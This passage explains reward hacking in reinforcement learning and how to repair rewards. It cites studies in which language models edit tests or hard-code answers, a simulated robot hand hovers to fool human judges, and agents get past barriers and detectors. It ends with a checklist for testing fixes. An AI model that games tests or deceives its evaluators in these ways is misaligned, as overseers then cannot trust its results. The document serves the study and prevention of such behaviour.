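The Countdown-Code models also started with some of the skill they needed. Fine-tuning had given them thousands of worked examples, most of them honest, so GRPO could reward correct answers from the start. When honest successes are rare, as in the harder programming problems, a group's average reward is low and even a heavily penalised cheat can score above it.

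These advantages may not carry over to larger programming jobs. Fixing a faulty test can be part of the work, so a monitor that flags every edited test would penalise honest responses. An agent working through many steps can also cheat in ways that a comparison of two files won't reveal, and some agents have left their test environments. Khalifa and colleagues note that their task covers only open cheating within a single response.

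For a task as simple as theirs, the designer could instead use a barrier, such as making the test file read-only or grading the submitted answer against the original puzzle. The model would then gain nothing by editing either file. Khalifa and colleagues recommend keeping the check in a file that the model can't change, in addition to penalising attempts to edit it. But such barriers block only some shortcuts. Before removing the first group of neurons, Ward and colleagues tested their model on LeetCode problems whose tests it could read but not edit. It hard-coded answers in 40.6 percent of responses, compared with 12.3 percent for the model before reinforcement learning.

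## Repairing the reward and testing the result

Grading Countdown-Code answers against the original puzzle works without anyone having to detect the cheating. The same approach can work for other agents if the designer finds the part of the reward that makes the shortcut worthwhile and changes it.

### A tester that collected near misses

In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) tried a barrier and then a new reward against the same shortcut. To find safety flaws in a mobile robot that carries parts around a car factory, they trained an agent to steer a simulated worker into collisions with the robot. In two of their three set-ups, the robot had a laser scanner that triggered an emergency stop when anyone came too close.

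The agent's reward at each time step was a risk score. A collision scored between 100 and 200, depending on how fast the worker and the robot were moving. If the robot was moving but not touching the worker, the score was $e^{-d}$, where d is the distance between them. This is about 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.14 at a distance of 2. If the robot was standing still, the score was 0.

The small scores were supposed to draw the agent towards the robot, but the agent often collected them without causing a collision. It walked in front of the robot, gained points as it got close and set off the scanner, which stopped the robot. It earned nothing while the robot was stopped, so it stepped out of the scanned zone, let the robot start again and walked back in. It repeated this until the 30-second limit.

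A rough calculation shows why this could be worthwhile. If the simulator scores the risk ten times a second, and the robot moves for half of the 30 seconds with the worker about a metre away, the agent collects about 55 points without any collision. A slow collision earns little more than 100, and the robot's controller is designed to prevent it. If fewer than half of the agent's attempts to cause a collision succeed, stepping in and out is the better policy.

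Huck and colleagues first added a rule that ended the episode if the worker stayed in the scanned zone for a long time without a collision. This reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, probably because the agent could still make short visits to the zone.

Huck and colleagues then changed the reward so that the agent received nothing until the last step, when it received the highest risk score of the episode. A near miss could earn at most 1 point, however often the agent repeated it, so even an attempt with a 1 percent chance of a collision was worth as much on average. They found no reward hacking in the test runs with this reward. Average computing time also fell by 19 to 61 percent, depending on the set-up.

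The agent with the new reward found more collisions than random behaviour did in 24 of 27 comparisons, while the agent with the accumulated reward did so in 19. The change could have made the agent worse at finding collisions, because a single reward at the end gives a learning algorithm much less guidance. Huck and colleagues stress that they studied only one robot and don't claim that the result holds generally.

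A penalty would have been awkward here because the obvious event to penalise is an emergency stop, and a worker who is trying to collide with the robot will often cause one too by setting off the scanner. A large penalty could therefore have taught the agent to keep its distance.

### When to change the reward

Changing the reward lowers S, the return from the shortcut. Once S is below H, the return from an honest attempt, the shortcut is the worse choice even without a penalty. It then no longer matters how often a sensor detects the shortcut or how often honest attempts set it off. Changing the reward is therefore most attractive when detection is poor or accidents are common, which is when penalties are least reliable.

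A reward is harder to repair when it leads to both the shortcut and the intended behaviour. The Gran Turismo researchers couldn't remove the reward for progress without removing the agent's incentive to drive fast, so they needed a penalty that grew with speed.

Sometimes a small adjustment to the reward is enough to stop an agent from exploiting it. Dharna and colleagues include an account by a developer named Whidden, who trained an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red. Progress in this game can take tens of thousands of actions, so he rewarded the agent for seeing new things. The program stored shrunken copies of past screens and gave a reward whenever the current screen differed enough from all of them.

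The agent soon left its starting room but then stayed in one part of the first town, where animated water and flowers and walking characters kept producing new combinations on the screen. Each combination counted as a discovery. Whidden raised the threshold for how different a screen had to be to count. The animations then stopped earning repeated rewards, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

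Penalising the agent for watching flowers would have required a list of every animation in the game. The threshold dealt with all the small ones at once, but like a penalty, it only works within a certain range. Suppose that animations change a screen by up to 5 units and that new places differ from old ones by at least 20. Any threshold between 5 and 20 works. If some new places differ by only 4 units, no threshold can reward all of them and still ignore the animations. Dharna and colleagues consider letting the agent detect that flowers are present but not their exact shape or colour. They warn that this might only move the problem, since the agent could look for endless novelty among the things it can still detect.

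### Progress bonuses that cancel

A bonus for progress can make it worthwhile for an agent to repeat the same stretch, as the toy car did. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed how to give such bonuses without creating this kind of loop.

The designer assigns every state, or situation, a number called its potential, written $\Phi$. States closer to the goal usually get a higher potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives this bonus on top of its ordinary reward:

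$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If we ignore the discount factor $\gamma$, the agent gains points when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses the same number when it moves back.

Suppose a cyclist can ride around a triangle with corners A, B and C, and can leave it at C to reach a goal. Every move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 10. The potentials are 0 at A, 3 at B, 6 at C and 0 at the goal, and there is no discounting. The table compares this with a simpler bonus of 3 points for every move towards the goal:

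| Move | No bonus | 3 points for progress | Difference in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| B to C | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| C back to A | −1 | −1 | −7 |
| C to the goal | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| Once around the triangle | −3 | 3 | −3 |
| From A straight to the goal | 7 | 16 | 7 |

With the simple bonus, each lap of the triangle earns 3 points, so the cyclist gains by circling until the episode ends. With potentials, a lap loses 3 points, the same as without any bonus, but the first two moves still encourage the learner early on.

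The bonuses cancel because each state's potential counts once as a gain, when the agent arrives, and once as a loss, when it leaves. Over an episode of T steps, only the first and last potentials remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential at the end is 0, every policy that starts in the same state receives the same total bonus, so the bonus can't change how the policies rank.

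The discount factor is easy to get wrong. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the three bonuses around the triangle are 2.7, 2.4 and −6, which add up to 0 after discounting. If the designer leaves $\gamma$ out of the formula, the bonuses are 3, 3 and −6, and the agent gains about 0.84 points on the first lap because the loss comes last and is discounted the most.

The potential at the end of an episode must also be 0, however the episode ends. Suppose the cyclist can also crash at C, and the designer lets a crashed bicycle keep C's potential of 6. Riding to C and crashing then earns 3 points instead of losing 3. In a task with a penalty for each step, this mistake would give the agent even more reason to end the episode early.

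The bicycle example has a real counterpart. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Klassen (2016) quotes their account of the failure in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the method. At first, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the way back.

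Ng and colleagues trace several well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that don't follow the formula. They also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of bonus is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

A potential would also repair the toy circuit's reward. Suppose the car's potential is the number of checkpoints it has passed, measured by its position on the road. A car that reverses over a checkpoint loses the point, and one that circles back to the same position gains nothing overall. With a discount factor of 0.99, a clean lap earns 6.1 points, while a car that shuttles 37 times before its lap earns only 1.4 because the bonus for finishing arrives later. Parking and crashing both earn 0. The designer deals with all four behaviours without having to detect any of them. The StarCraft agents that let enemy shields regenerate could have had a similar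 reward, which subtracted a point they had earned for damage whenever a point of shield regrew.

Choosing good potentials requires some knowledge of the task. Klassen notes that the ideal potential of a state is the best return the agent can get from there, which the designer usually doesn't know but may be able to estimate. In one of his examples, the agent loses 1 point per step and moves in the chosen direction about 80 percent of the time, so a state eight cells from the goal gets a potential of −8/0.8, or −10.

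### What a potential leaves unchanged

This method preserves the best policy under the underlying reward, even if that policy is a shortcut. If OpenAI had kept the CoastRunners score and added a potential for progress around the course, circling in the lagoon would have remained the better policy, because the boat would still have earned points for hitting the targets. In the toy circuit, however, the faulty bonus was the bonus for progress, so the designer could replace it.

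A potential is useful because it leaves the best policy unchanged, so it can't replace a penalty, which has to change it. Suppose a racing car gets through a corner fastest by grinding along the wall, and a designer gives every position against the wall a low potential. The car loses points when it touches the wall but gets them back when it leaves, so grinding along the wall is still the best policy.

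The guarantee also covers only the rewards, not whether a learning algorithm will find the best policy or find it faster with the bonus than without. A badly chosen potential can lead an agent towards a dead end for much of its training.

### Why a patch carries no guarantee

A stronger result would be a proxy that is safe to train on however far the agent improves. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) study when this is possible. They compare a proxy with the true reward, which measures exactly what the designer wants, and call the pair hackable if there are two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. If there are none, a change of policy that raises the proxy return never lowers the true return.

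Their main theorem is discouraging. If the agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The result still holds if we consider only nearly optimal policies, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. The proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this omission is harmless, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on it than cleaning the other two rooms, which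 are worth twice as much under the true reward.

Even the first proxy is hackable if policies can choose at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time earns 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward, while one that always cleans the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Random choices let a policy's return take any value between the returns of the individual choices, so a small disagreement between two rewards is enough to put some pair of policies in the wrong order.

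Adding a penalty to a reward therefore almost never produces a proxy on which every improvement is safe. A barrier doesn't avoid the theorem either. After the designer removes reverse gear from the toy car, the car can still mix its other actions in any proportion, and the theorem applies to the policies that remain.

A patch can work despite the theorem. In the grid boat race, a penalty of 0.1 points for backing off an arrow tile makes the proper course the best policy. The patched reward is still hackable in the formal sense because it ranks some policies in the wrong order. A boat that moves back and forth collects 45 points and makes no progress, while a boat that sails one tile and then stops loses 97 points but makes some progress. This error hardly matters because training should lead to neither policy.

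Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It treats a pair of policies as evidence of hackability even if no learning algorithm would ever find them, and it ignores how much the proxy and true rewards disagree about them. They write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking" and that designers have usually been able to avoid the problem in practice. They recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deploying it.

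### Fixes that fail with stronger agents

A reward that passes validation with one agent may still fail with a more capable one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), using nine faulty proxy rewards in four simulated environments: road traffic, a COVID-19 response, blood sugar control and the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the size of the agent's neural networks by factors of 100 to 10,000 and measured a separate true reward.

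In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those, it fell suddenly at a certain network size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. One of the four involved cars joining a motorway. The designer wanted journeys to be short on average, but the agent's reward was the average speed of the traffic. Agents with small networks let the car they controlled merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped it on the slip road, so the motorway traffic moved faster but the stopped car didn't complete its journey.

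Two of the other traffic cases had a penalty that was too small. When the penalty was for changing lanes, the true reward dropped suddenly once the networks were large enough. When it was for accelerating, the true reward didn't fall at any size tested. A designer who had tried both with a small network would have had no reason to treat them differently.

Factors other than network size also affected the true reward. In a version of Riverraid whose proxy reward gave too little weight to smooth flying, longer training lowered the true reward after an initial period in which it rose with the proxy. Larger networks did not lower it. In the traffic simulation, letting the agent control its acceleration more finely lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same. More frequent testing for infections, which gave the COVID-19 agent better information, had a similar but smaller effect.

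The invented bridge shows one reason why a penalty that deters a weak agent can fail to deter a skilled one. Suppose an agent has to aim its leap to collect the 14-point bonus, and a weak agent hits it only half the time. With a penalty of 3 points, leaping earns the weak agent 4 points on average, far less than crossing. An agent that always hits the bonus earns 11 points by leaping, more than the 10 it would earn from a perfect crossing. Skill at the intended task raises H and reduces accidents, which makes a penalty easier to set. But skill at the shortcut raises S, and skill at avoiding the sensor lowers d. As the agent improves, the same penalty can therefore become safer or less safe, depending on which of these changes fastest.

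Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically, by comparing a policy's choices with those of a policy that people had already approved. They measured how often a detector gave a bad policy a higher warning score than a good one. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. One detector was right 88.9 percent of the time on a traffic bottleneck but 45.2 percent in the COVID-19 simulation. Every detector they tested fell below 60 percent on at least one task.

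These experiments used small simulations and much smaller networks than current systems have, so the sizes at which behaviour changed don't carry over to other tasks. But a test result can also stop being valid when the designer trains an agent for longer or prepares it differently, even if its size and reward stay the same. The hide-and-seek seekers eventually got past the locked ramps, and the Countdown-Code models learned to cheat only after fine-tuning.

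### Testing a fix, step by step

The following tests run roughly from the cheapest to the most demanding. Each one can reveal a failure that the earlier ones miss.

1. **Measure the true aim separately.** The designer needs a measure that the agent never trains on, such as progress around the track or average journey time. If the proxy return rises while this measure stays flat or falls, the agent is exploiting the reward. A high correlation between the two early in training is not enough. Pan and colleagues found reward hacking even where the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated.

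2. **Count penalties, refusals and early endings.** A falling number of penalties can mean that the fix worked, that the agent has stopped trying or that it ends episodes before the penalties arrive. Counting attempts and recording how each episode ends tells these apart. If the penalties continue while the return stays high, the agent is paying them and carrying on. The designer should also keep separate counts for any conditions that the agent can distinguish, such as whether a supervisor is present.

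3. **Watch recorded episodes.** This can reveal a shortcut that nobody thought to count. In another version of Riverraid, the reward was for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, and some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level. Any counter for shots or crashes would have shown a perfect record. The sample has to be large enough: if an agent uses a shortcut in 5 percent of episodes, 20 random episodes have a 36 percent chance of missing it, while 59 have less than a 5 percent chance. It also helps to watch the episodes with the highest returns, and to record them from more than one angle. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the people judging it thought it had grasped the object.

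4. **Sweep the penalty size.** A designer can train agents with penalties of 0, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300. The run with no penalty confirms that the agent can still find the shortcut. If the agent goes straight from using the shortcut to refusing the task, the workable range is very narrow or doesn't exist. On the invented bridge, this sweep includes three workable penalties for an agent that slips 1 percent of the time, but none for one that slips 9 percent of the time. If the shortcut is equally common at every size, the sensor is probably missing it, and the designer should improve the sensor or change the reward.

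5. **Retrain from several seeds and with a stronger learner.** A seed is the number that sets the random choices in a training run. If a fix fails in a third of runs, three runs have a 30 percent chance of all succeeding by luck, while ten have less than a 2 percent chance. A stronger learner can reveal a fix that works only because the agent isn't yet skilled enough to get around it. Since the Riverraid agents passed the test with larger networks and failed with longer training, the designer should vary both, along with the precision of the agent's actions and sensors.

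6. **Remove the barrier.** If a copy of the agent fails without the barrier while learning is switched off, it was relying on the barrier. If a second copy takes up the shortcut when it continues training without the barrier, the reward still favours the shortcut, and the barrier has to be reliable for as long as the agent keeps learning. Rules that end an episode early need the same two tests.

7. **Search for new shortcuts.** The designer can train a second agent to look for behaviour that earns a high proxy return but scores badly on the separate measure. This can reveal a shortcut that was less rewarding than the one the fix removed, and that ordinary training hasn't found yet. The factory study suggests that a trained searcher usually finds more failures than random behaviour does, although not a much wider variety. With a scanner on the robot, none of the methods found all nine types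 of collision in any set-up. Starting the search from different situations and running a random search alongside it should therefore help. The searcher can also exploit its own reward, as the simulated worker did.

Dharna and colleagues advise designers not to trust a new objective even after extensive testing. If the search finds another shortcut, fixing it will change which behaviour has the highest return, so the designer has to repeat the tests from the first step.
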